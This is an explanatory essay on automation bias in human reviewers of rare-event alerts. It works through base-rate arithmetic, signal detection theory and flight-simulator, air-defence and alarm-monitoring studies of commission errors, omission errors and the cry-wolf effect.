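# Automation bias and how human reviewers use automated alerts for rare events

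## What an alert and a silence tell a reviewer when the event is rare

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. Much of the early research, in the 1990s, was on pilots. The term has since spread to radiology, military command and human review of AI output.

Many reviewers watch for something that seldom happens, such as a knife in a suitcase, a tumour in a mammogram, two aircraft on converging courses, or a harmful step in an AI agent's log. A machine examines the same material and flags part of it. Harmless cases are so much more common that most flags are false and most unflagged cases are harmless. Reviewers eventually notice both patterns and adjust how carefully they look. Whether this adjustment is a mistake depends on a short calculation that is easy to get wrong.

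### The terms

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center on a series of laboratory studies, divides automation bias errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong alert or advice, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy because software marked a shadow that earlier images show to be harmless. An omission error is missing an event because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist passes over a visible tumour in a mammogram on which the software left no mark. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies the same definitions to users of AI systems. However, *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, uses "automation bias" only for wrong advice and connects missing advice with "complacency", a word whose meaning researchers dispute.

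Compliance and reliance are behaviours, and neither is an error in itself. Meyer drew the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, which analysed how people ought to respond to warnings. Compliance is how readily a person acts when an alert sounds. An air traffic controller who turns an aircraft at every conflict warning complies fully. Reliance is how far a person refrains from checking when no alert sounds. A baggage screener who lets every unflagged bag through at a glance relies heavily. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016) prefers these terms to "trust" because an observer can see whether someone complied or relied. Trust is a poor guide to behaviour, since people have reported high trust in a machine and then switched it off to do the job by hand. The paper uses "over-compliance" for accepting every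 suggestion without confirming it, and "over-reliance" for taking a missing alarm as proof that all is well and not monitoring for a significant time.

A silence is the absence of an alert on a case the machine has examined. If the software crashed before it examined a suitcase, a reviewer can't infer anything about the suitcase from the missing alert.

### Ten thousand cases

Suppose a reviewer has 10,000 cases and 100 of them contain the event, a prevalence of 1%. The alert has a sensitivity of 90%, so it catches 90 of the 100 events. It also fires on 5% of the 9,900 cases without the event, which makes 495 false alarms.

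That gives 585 alerts, of which 90 mark a real event, so the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) is 15%. The other 9,415 cases trigger no alert, but 10 of them contain an event, so the false omission rate (the share of silent cases that contain an event) is 0.11%.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same two figures without any counting:

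P(event, given an alert) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

P(event, given a silence) = (0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.001 / 0.9415 ≈ 0.11%

The numerator of each fraction is the chance that a case contains an event and produces that output. The denominator is the chance that a case produces that output, whether or not it contains an event.

It would be a mistake to conclude that an alert which is wrong 85% of the time is a bad alert. Before it sounded, the odds of an event were 1 to 99. An alert is 18 times as likely on a case with the event as on a case without it (90% against 5%), so it raises the odds to 18 to 99. A silence divides the odds by 9.5, to about 1 to 940. Both outputs are highly informative. The alerts are mostly false because events were so scarce to begin with, and the same machine looks quite different where events are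 more common:

| Events in 10,000 cases | Alerts | Share of alerts that are true | Share of silences that hide an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,350 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 585 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 10 | about 509 | 1.8% | 0.011% |

*Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* uses a breathalyser to explain why a positive result is less likely to be correct when the event is rarer. As the share of drunk drivers falls, the same device produces fewer true positives and, because more drivers are sober, more false positives.

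People, including professionals, do this calculation badly in their heads. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested 28 radiologists on computer-aided detection (CAD), software that flags suspicious images, or places within them, for a human reader. On each trial, the radiologists learned how common breast cancer was in a group of patients, the hit rate and false-alarm rate of an imaginary CAD program, and whether the program had called a mammogram positive or negative. They then estimated the chance of cancer without seeing the mammogram. On average, their estimates were 30 percentage points above the answer from Bayes' rule, and the prevalence of cancer did not significantly affect them.

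The radiologists also overestimated the probability of cancer after negative results. In some trials the program had a hit rate of 100%, so a negative result ruled cancer out by definition, but the radiologists still gave cancer some probability. Someone who acted on estimates like these would spend too much time checking cases the program had not flagged. This suggests that reviewers don't always believe whatever the machine reports, though only three of the 28 radiologists were mammography specialists, and estimating a probability on a slider is different from making a decision about a patient.

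### When skipping a silent case is reasonable

Looking costs something, usually time. Let *p* be the chance that a case contains an event, *h* the share of the events present that a look finds, *M* the cost of a miss and *c* the cost of a look (including, on average, the cost of following up the reader's own false alarms). A look saves *p* × *h* × *M* on average, so it pays when

*M* / *c* > 1 / (*p* × *h*)

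Suppose a reviewer who checks a case has a 70% chance of finding an event that is present. With no alert system, the probability of an event, *p*, is 1%, and checking a case is worthwhile if missing an event is more than about 143 times as bad as the effort of checking. After a silence, *p* is 10 in 9,415 and that threshold rises to about 1,345 times. After an alert, the threshold is about 9 times.

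If each look takes thirty seconds, a reader without an alert system spends about 71 minutes for each event she finds. With the system, she spends under five minutes per event found among flagged cases and more than eleven hours among silent ones. Checking all 9,415 silent cases would take 78 hours and turn up seven events. The alert system is meant to let her check less. If preventing a miss justifies up to 500 looks, she should check every case when she has no alerts, but can correctly skip the silent cases when she does, even though she will then miss ten events, seven of which she would have found by checking.

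Whether a reviewer is right to skip items the machine left unflagged depends on how much harm a miss would do. Missing a bomb in a suitcase is surely worse than making 1,345 checks, so the unflagged bags are worth checking, but a clumsy sentence in a machine-written summary surely doesn't justify that much work.

The threshold also depends on two numbers that a reviewer seldom knows. One is her own success rate on silent cases. An event that the machine failed to catch may be a faint one, hard for her as well. If a look finds only 35% of such events, the threshold doubles to 2,690 looks and skipping becomes easier to defend. (If person and machine fail on different sorts of event, she may do better than 70%, and the threshold falls.)

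A reviewer can also be wrong about the machine's sensitivity. Suppose she believes it is 90% when it is really 50%, with the same rate of false alarms. The 9,455 cases without an alert then include 50 events, and checking these cases is worthwhile if missing an event is more than about 270 times as bad as having to check a case. She will think the threshold is 1,345. If the true ratio is between 270 and 1,345, she will skip cases she ought to check because she overestimates the machine's sensitivity.

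### What would make it a bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) sets out two philosophical accounts of bias in general. The first treats a bias as a neutral and often useful way of coping with uncertainty. The second treats it as a systematic departure from a genuine norm of rationality, morality or good belief. On the second account, reduced checking is a bias only if the reviewer regularly checks less than she ought to. One candidate norm is that she ought to check silent cases if a miss is worse than 1,345 looks. If that condition holds and she has the time, but she still habitually passes over silent cases, her reduced checking is a bias in this sense.

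Jovchevski and colleagues add that an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the machine's output was within the person's reach. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction shows automation bias if his instruments visibly disagree with it, but not if nothing contradicts it. In the example of 10,000 cases, looking at the silent cases would reveal seven of the ten hidden events, so at most seven of a reviewer's ten misses can be due to bias, even if she ought to have looked at every silent case. Jovchevski and colleagues would also excuse errors caused by an unreasonable workload. A reviewer who has five seconds for each case may miss a great deal, and whoever set that pace is at fault.

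Where the conditions do hold, the authors distinguish a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, a person follows an alert or a silence without consulting readily accessible evidence. In the strong form, the person knows of contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They think the weak form is probably negligence, and that the strong form amounts to deference because the person treats the machine as the higher authority. A rule that forces reviewers to open every image would therefore help only those who had not been looking.

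*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which introduces a questionnaire on the subject, reports that definitions of complacency generally require both monitoring below a normative rate and a resulting failure of performance. The second requirement is a doubtful test of how someone behaved. A reviewer who neglects dangerous cases on a day when none of them contains an event has checked too little without causing a failure, while the reviewer whose misses would have taken 500 looks to catch did nothing wrong but has ten failures.

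The harder problem is that experimenters rarely know how much checking is right. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses this directly by assigning a penalty to the way people divide their attention in a flight simulation and working out the best strategy, which can then be compared with their actual monitoring. Most experiments only compare people who have the machine with people who don't. That comparison can show that a silence reduced checking, but showing that it reduced checking too much requires a penalty or some other norm.

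### Gains on flagged events and losses on unflagged ones

Every event either draws a flag or does not, so the share of events that a person finds with a machine's help splits into two parts:

overall detection = alert sensitivity × detection on flagged events + (1 − alert sensitivity) × detection on unflagged events

This formula holds by definition, however reviewers respond to the aid. It separates flagged events from unflagged ones, so a gain on one group doesn't hide a loss on the other. Suppose a reader finds 70% of events unaided. With an aid of 90% sensitivity, she finds 95% of the flagged events but only 40% of the unflagged ones, for an overall rate of 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5%. If the aid has 50% sensitivity and she finds 90% of the flagged events and 40% of the rest, her overall rate is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 65%, which is worse than with no aid.

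With either aid, her detection of unflagged events falls from 70% to 40%. In every hundred events, the better aid leads her to miss three more unflagged events but catch 22 or 23 more flagged ones. With the poorer aid, she misses 15 more unflagged events and catches 10 more flagged ones. If she detects 90% of flagged events and 40% of unflagged ones, the aid has to flag more than 60% of events for her to catch more in total than she would alone. A study therefore needs to report total detection to show whether people do better with the aid, and detection of unflagged events to show whether they have stopped looking.

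In Skitka's experiment, eighty students did a simplified flying task with 100 events to respond to, and half of them had an automated aid that prompted them. The aid gave no prompt on six events and wrong directions on six others. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, while unaided students missed 0.18. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Compared with the unaided group, they got about 11 more right among the 88 events on which the aid was correct, about 2 fewer among the six without a prompt, and about 4 fewer among the six with wrong directions.

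The scores do not fit the formula exactly, because Skitka counted any response to an unprompted event, even the wrong button, as noticing it. The events were also not rare. Still, the same people showed both a clear loss and a net gain.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar split among 120 medical students who wrote prescriptions on a simulated system. In simple scenarios, correct decision support cut their omission errors (prescribing mistakes they failed to detect) by 38.3% compared with no support, and incorrect support raised them by 33.3%. At those rates, support that was correct in a little under half of the scenarios would leave the total number of omission errors unchanged.

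The unaided figure of 70% is an average over all events, and the events that a machine leaves unflagged may be harder than average. A fair comparison tests aided and unaided people on the same unflagged events, as Skitka did. The identity also covers only cases that contain an event, so a reader who reports everything scores 100% on it, and her false alarms have to be measured separately.

### Seeing less and demanding more

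Two radiologists may each find 44% of tumours but miss the rest for different reasons. Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish those reasons. In the theory, every case provides some amount of evidence for the event, such as how suspicious a shadow looks. Cases with an event provide more evidence on average than cases without one, but the two groups overlap, so some harmless shadows look more suspicious than some tumours. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that performance then depends on two quantities. One is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups, which measures how well a person tells events from non-events. The other is the criterion, the amount of evidence the person requires before reporting an event.

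Both come from two observed figures, the hit rate (the share of events reported, or one minus the miss rate) and the false-alarm rate (the share of event-free cases reported as events). *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, and a positive c means that the person leans towards "no". A reader who starts with 70% hits and 5% false alarms can fall to 44% hits in either of these ways:

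| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| After a stricter criterion | 44% | 1% | 2.17 | 1.24 |
| After a loss of d′ | 44% | 17% | 0.81 | 0.56 |

The reader with the stricter criterion can still tell tumours from harmless shadows as well as before, but she needs stronger evidence before she reports anything, so she reports fewer of both. If she is persuaded to report what she finds moderately suspicious, she returns to 70% hits and 5% false alarms. The reader whose d′ has fallen confuses tumours with shadows more often, so her hits fall and her false alarms rise. If she only lowers her criterion, she has to report about 39% of the event-free images to get back to 70% hits. To reach 70% without that many false alarms, she needs better images, more time or a rest.

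Criteria, by contrast, change with circumstances. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes that people can adjust them to the payoffs for hits and false alarms, and Skinner and Giesbrecht list prevalence, instructions and rewards among the factors that shift them. People miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer. This low-prevalence effect could in principle come from changes in either sensitivity or criteria.

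An alert ought to move the reader's criterion too. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, she minimises the expected harm by reporting a tumour when the likelihood ratio of her evidence (how many times as common it is in images with a tumour as in images without one) exceeds the odds against a tumour. For the machine in the example, those odds are 5.5 to 1 after an alert and about 940 to 1 after a silence. She should therefore report a shadow with a likelihood ratio of 20 in a flagged image but not in a silent one. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio after a silence drops to about 9.4, and she should report the shadow in both. (This assumes that her evidence and the machine's are independent given the truth about the case, which is seldom exactly true.) A stricter criterion on silent cases can thus be sound judgement. But a reader who spends two seconds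 on them when she used to spend thirty has less evidence to judge by, and her d′ will probably fall.

The machine has its own d′ and criterion, and its designers choose the criterion. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the usual choice in safety work as a fail-safe approach, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible, and most alarms are false. In the worked example, a designer could raise the alert's sensitivity from 90% to 95%, with no improvement in d′, by letting it fire on 10% of event-free cases. The number of alerts would rise from 585 to 1,085, and the share of true ones would fall from 15% to about 9%. Only five events would go without an alert. The reviewer would have more reason to skip a silent case but also more false alerts to work through.

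It is hard to tell whether a reviewer's criterion or d′ has changed. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that people who watch for rare targets often give hardly any false alarms. A false-alarm rate near zero has little room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks the same in the data as a loss of d′. A reviewer with a 1% false-alarm rate who sees 100 event-free images will give one false alarm on average. Whether she gives none or two is mostly chance, but her calculated d′ depends heavily on it.

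## Simulated flight: acting on wrong alerts and missing events without one

Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from flight simulators, where experimenters decide in advance which events the automation will miss and when it will give a wrong alert. They can then link each participant's mistake to a specific missing or wrong alert, which is seldom possible with real baggage or patients.

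### Students with and without an aid

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored its systems and recommended actions. The previous section gave scores from Skitka's NASA report, which seems to describe the same experiment in more detail.

Each student flew eight trials of a little over eight minutes. The main task was to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target with a joystick, which needed steady attention. Elsewhere on the screen, a square crossed a map, and the student had to press one of two buttons whenever it touched a red or blue triangle. Gauges also moved into a red zone occasionally, and the student had to press the button for that gauge, or a separate reset button if three went red together. Half the students also had an automated aid, which announced events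 in a corner of the screen and told them what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events and give wrong advice, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

As the previous section reported, the aided students missed far more of the six events without a prompt than the unaided students did. Without the unaided group, those misses would not show that the silence did any harm, because the events might simply have been hard to notice. But the unaided students caught nearly all of the same six. The events were easy to see for anyone who was looking, so the likeliest explanation for the extra misses is that students with an aid had come to wait for its prompts. (The discussion in Skitka's report says that the aided group caught 65% of these events, but the average number of misses that it gives works out at 59% caught.)

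Events in this experiment occurred every 40 seconds on average, but students with the aid had to find one without help only about once every eleven minutes. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did nothing, so to be sure of catching every gauge event, a student had to look at least once every ten seconds, or 400 times over the whole session. An unaided student who did this would find 78 gauge events, while an aided student would find only four that the aid had not announced.

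By the threshold in the previous section, it may therefore have been reasonable for students with the aid to look somewhat less. Nobody can calculate how much less, because Skitka didn't assign a value to a miss. However, these students don't seem to have gained anything elsewhere from looking less. They tracked the target no better than students without the aid and found the experiment just as difficult.

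Participants estimated on average that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. By their estimate, about 19 events would go unannounced rather than six, which would have given them more reason to watch the gauges. They therefore did not look at them less because they thought the aid was nearly perfect.

Students who agreed more strongly on a questionnaire that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map tended to make more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Because they answered after flying, their ratings may describe how they had behaved without explaining it.

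In the 1999 paper, students with the automated aid did better over all 100 events, but those without it did better on the twelve events where the aid failed. The abstract states that participants without automation outperformed those who had it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) made the same claim and said the gap should worry anyone who designs cockpits. A reader of either could easily conclude that the aided students did worse overall.

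### Why people follow a wrong directive

The aid's six wrong directives included reports that a gauge was in the red when it was not. Students followed 3.92 of the six on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. The unaided group received no directives, so it can't provide a baseline for this error.

A student who obeyed a wrong directive might never have looked at the gauge, or might have looked and believed the aid anyway. These are the weak and strong forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish, and they need different remedies. Skitka tried to tell them apart with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engined airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each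 student made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges, and with an airport either near or far.

When the students could easily see both sources, they mostly followed whichever was more reliable. Across all their choices, they showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator follow wrong directives because they fail to check, not because they check and then discount what they find.

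The inference is reasonable, but the scenario removed most of what makes checking hard. The students could see both readings, were told how reliable each was, and had no joystick to attend to. The average also hides a split. The two most common scores correspond to siding with the computer in 12 of the 18 choices and siding with the gauges in 12, so some people may well discount a gauge that they have read.

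Professional pilots make both kinds of error too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are mostly computer displays, fly simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors, including a false engine-fire message that the other instruments did not support. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had never appeared.

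These false memories make the cause of a commission error harder to establish. A pilot who remembers seeing a confirming sign will report that he checked, even if he didn't. An investigator who relies on interviews will underestimate how often people act on a message alone, and will struggle to tell a pilot who never looked from one who misread what he saw.

### Accountability, training and a second crew member

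Mosier and colleagues also made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for both their performance and how they used the automation did double-check more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this link in an analysis after the fact, and it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel responsible. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reported a separate experiment in which participants made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, so imposed accountability can apparently help in some conditions.

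Cockpits have traditionally relied on a second person to catch one person's lapses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this safeguard with 144 students, and Skitka's NASA report gives the figures. Of these students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot handled the controls while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

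The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unprompted events, or 31%, and pairs did not do significantly better than students working alone. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots were busy with their multiplication, which explains part of why the pairs did not do better. The pairs also shared a single aid, so when it failed to alert one student it failed to alert the other, and each could assume that the other was watching.

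The researchers also varied the training, telling some students that they could verify the aid's directives, telling others that they must, and teaching a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The third group still followed 2.59 of the six wrong directives (43%) on average, though this was fewer than the 3.84 followed after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify directives did not significantly reduce commission errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the screen beside each directive.

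None of the training reduced omission errors. The likely reason is that a directive shows a student who has learned to be suspicious when to check. When the system gives no alert, she has to remember to keep checking throughout the flight without a cue. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that even the term "over-reliance" can lead people to misunderstand such errors and choose remedies that don't work. They note that organisations favour training and changes in procedure, which address only some of the causes.

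### The Patriot shootdowns

Outside the simulator, people have died after crews acted on a machine's wrong alert. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming radar-homing missile. The crew fired, and both airmen died. In April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The battery had received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly. The crew made a commission error, but it is less clear that they showed automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it. That definition requires contrary evidence to be available, and the crew had little to check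 against in the time they had. Much of the fault surely lies with those who set the procedures and trained crews to trust the classification.

### Constant and changing reliability

The students in Skitka's experiments used an aid that failed at the same rate throughout. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments, with 40 people in all, on whether a constant failure rate is itself part of the problem. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), describes the procedure for 24 adults.

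These participants tracked a target and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand while a computer monitored four meters. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, falsely indicating that all was well, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

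For half the participants, the computer's reliability never changed. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for some of them and nine (56.25%) for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels from block to block. Both halves had to find an average of about four and a half malfunctions per block themselves.

In the first ten minutes, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. After that, the group whose computer varied in reliability did much better, and after the fourth block they were finding more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed. The group whose computer had constant reliability continued to find these at a low rate. In the last two blocks, the computer stopped detecting malfunctions altogether, and the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

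Parasuraman and colleagues explain the gap with psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of a "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed attitude that people form when they first encounter a device and that similar encounters reinforce. Someone who sees the computer behave consistently decides early on what it is like and stops reconsidering. Another explanation is that checking the meters is more informative when the computer's reliability varies. A look can then show whether the computer is in a good or bad period, which is useful to know for the next several minutes. People with a steady computer learn less from each look. Both explanations predict more checking when reliability changes, so the detection rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between them.

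When the computer's reliability stayed constant, it made no significant difference whether that reliability was high, leaving people two malfunctions to find in a block, or low, leaving them seven. This is surprising, because if people closely matched how much they looked to how much there was to find, those with seven should have looked more and caught a larger share. But there were only six people at each level, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

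In the 1993 paper, participants who only had to monitor the meters, with no tracking or fuel to manage, detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability. The failures were therefore not too faint to see. The result also suggests that automation alone does not make people inattentive, since detection suffered when participants had other tasks as well.

### Whether missed events prove complacency

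Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki disagreed that such results demonstrate complacency. A person with several tasks can't watch everything at once, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention in the best possible way. In their view, a low detection rate is evidence of complacency only if she also looked at the automated task less often than she should have.

Suppose a fault lasts ten seconds and an operator looks at the meter every thirty seconds. If faults begin at random moments, she will catch only a third of them, even if she reads the meter perfectly every time. To catch them all, she would have to look three times as often. Whether she should depends on what would happen to the tracking and the fuel while she checked the meter, and her detection rate doesn't measure that.

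The experiment's instructions strengthen the objection. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants that the computer would monitor the meters and that they should focus on tracking and fuel management. Participants also had to supervise the computer and catch what it missed, but they could reasonably have thought the meters mattered less than the other tasks.

However, the people whose automation changed in reliability found far more failures without doing significantly worse at tracking or fuel management, and they were no slower to respond. If the constant-reliability group had been giving up detection to do better at their other tasks, they should have had higher tracking or fuel scores. As far as the experiment could measure, they could have caught more failures without doing worse at those tasks. This is the best evidence in the data that they checked the automation too little, although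 a comparison of two groups of twelve could miss a small drop in performance.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied the stricter test to earlier data from this kind of simulation, with mixed results. According to the model, the best pattern of looking is the same however reliable the computer is. This is odd given the calculation in the previous section, where a more sensitive alert made silent cases less worth checking. The result presumably depends on the penalties the model assigns. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others, which supports the claim that they divided their attention badly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

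Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, replied that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of how people divide their attention between a machine's output, the raw information behind it and their other tasks. An operator with manual tasks to do shifts attention towards them and away from the automated task that seems under control. This doesn't require laziness or any particular belief about the machine. Her attention can also fail while she is looking straight at a drifting pointer, so that she doesn't register it.

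They report that both effects occur in experts as well as novices, that practice does not eliminate complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That last claim is stronger than the crew study supports, because teaching students about the errors cut the number of wrong directives they followed by about a third.

The two positions partly address different questions. Moray and Inagaki ask whether a person looked less often than she should have, while Parasuraman and Manzey explain why she missed something. An experimenter could test the positions against each other by using an eye tracker to record where and when people look. The experimenter would also have to set explicit penalties for missed failures and poor tracking, so that the best rate of looking could be calculated and compared with the actual rate.

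The operator in the earlier example looks every thirty seconds. If that is the best rate given the penalties, and she catches a third of the faults, Moray and Inagaki are right that she is not complacent. If the best rate is once every fifteen seconds, she is looking half as often as she should. If she looks every thirty seconds but catches only a fifth of the faults, she is responding to only 60% of the faults she looks at. Parasuraman and Manzey's account explains why she misses the other 40%, but her rate of looking doesn't.

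Another check would be to raise the penalty for missed failures. If people then look more often, by about as much as the new best rate requires, their earlier misses were probably a deliberate tradeoff. If they keep looking at the old rate, or look more often but still don't notice the pointer, the low detection rate was a failure of attention.

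## Air traffic control and alarm monitoring: how false alarms and missed events change responses

In Parasuraman's experiments, the computer's only errors were missed malfunctions. Most real alarms instead give many false warnings and miss few events. These two kinds of error probably change people's behaviour in different ways.

### What each kind of error should do

Meyer's distinction between compliance with alerts and reliance on silences implies that compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are true, while reliance should depend on the share of silences that are safe. False alarms should therefore lower compliance without affecting reliance, and missed events should lower reliance without affecting compliance.

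In the example of 10,000 cases, doubling the number of false alarms from 495 to 990 lowers the share of alerts that are true from 15% to about 8%. The share of cases without an alert that contain an event stays at about 0.11%. The reviewer therefore has more reason to doubt an alert, but no more reason to check a case without one.

In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found that when a simulated cockpit display gave more false alerts about nearby aircraft, people complied with the alerts less but did better at their other task. A system that alerts more readily also misses fewer events, so people can rely on it to monitor traffic while it is silent.

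### When false alarms damage both

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested the prediction more stringently in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* and got a different result. (A journal version followed in 2007.) Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to combine the positions of a needle and a coloured bar, then press a key if the total fell outside a permitted range that changed every thirty seconds.

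Each student completed 80 thirty-second trials, and the gauge failed in half of them. Eight students worked unaided. The others had a synthetic voice that announced failures, and they knew in advance whether it made mistakes and, if so, which kind.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | d′ | Response time after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) |
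| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

Compliance changed as Meyer's distinction predicts. Students whose aid gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, presumably because they read the gauge first. Students whose aid missed failures responded immediately to its few alarms, which was sensible because those alarms were always true.

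Reliance did not follow the prediction. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its silence always meant the gauge was in range. To find out whether students looked at the gauge anyway, Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error only in the seconds before any failure or false alarm. The error averaged 243 in this group, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect aid and 131 in the group with no aid. It averaged 182 among students whose aid missed four failures out of five, though this was not significantly different from the false-alarm group. False alarms had apparently drawn students' attention to the gauge even during silences they could have trusted.

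In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the gaze of people flying a simulated drone. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that study led people to look more at the gauges the alarm monitored and less at their other tasks.

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. A voice that keeps interrupting may be distracting. A false alarm is also much easier to notice than a missed failure, so it may make people trust the whole system less, even when no alarm sounds. Or students may have been reading the gauge early so they could judge an alarm quickly when it came.

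The students' behaviour would look more reasonable if they were reading the gauge before the alarm sounded. The voice alarm came in 72 of their 80 trials, always between five and twelve seconds after the start. Someone who expects to verify an alarm nine times out of ten has a good reason to check the gauge beforehand, even if she trusts that no alarm means no problem. But students who had just read the gauge should have judged the alarm quickly. These students responded more slowly than those with no aid, which counts against this explanation.

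The paper's conclusion that false alarms do more harm than misses is fair for this task. But the students with the miss-prone aid caught 95% of the failures it missed, because they could read the gauge themselves and had at least eighteen seconds to do it. Misses would surely do more harm than they did here if the events were hard to see without help, or if a person had to check thousands of cases that raised no alert. The gauge also failed in half the trials, which gave students far more practice at finding failures than a baggage screener gets at finding knives.

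### The cry-wolf effect and response matching

The students with the false-alarm-prone aid still reported 93% of the failures it flagged. In other settings, people who hear many false alarms respond late or stop responding. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and usually trace the idea to Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms.

It is less clear how many alarms have to be false before people's responses change. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) review the early evidence in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, and slowly when only 25% were.

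Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter. About 10% of participants used a strategy of answering every alarm or none.

Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. In the example of 10,000 cases, the machine gives 585 alerts, and 90 of them (15%) are true. A person who matches answers 15% of the alerts, which is also 90. If she picks those 90 blindly, only about 14 of them will be true, and she will ignore the other 76 true alerts.

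| What she does with 585 alerts | True alerts ignored | False alerts answered | Cost if a miss is as bad as a needless response | Cost if a miss is 100 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all | 0 | 495 | 495 | 495 |
| Matches | 76 | 76 | 152 | about 7,700 |
| Ignores all | 90 | 0 | 90 | 9,000 |

Matching, which means answering alerts only as often as they prove true, is never the best policy. If a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a needless response, the operator should answer every alert, and if it is less bad than that, she should ignore them all. Laboratory experiments often penalise both errors equally, which makes matching look like a small mistake. When a miss is a hundred times as bad as a needless response, matching does more than fifteen times as much harm as answering every alert.

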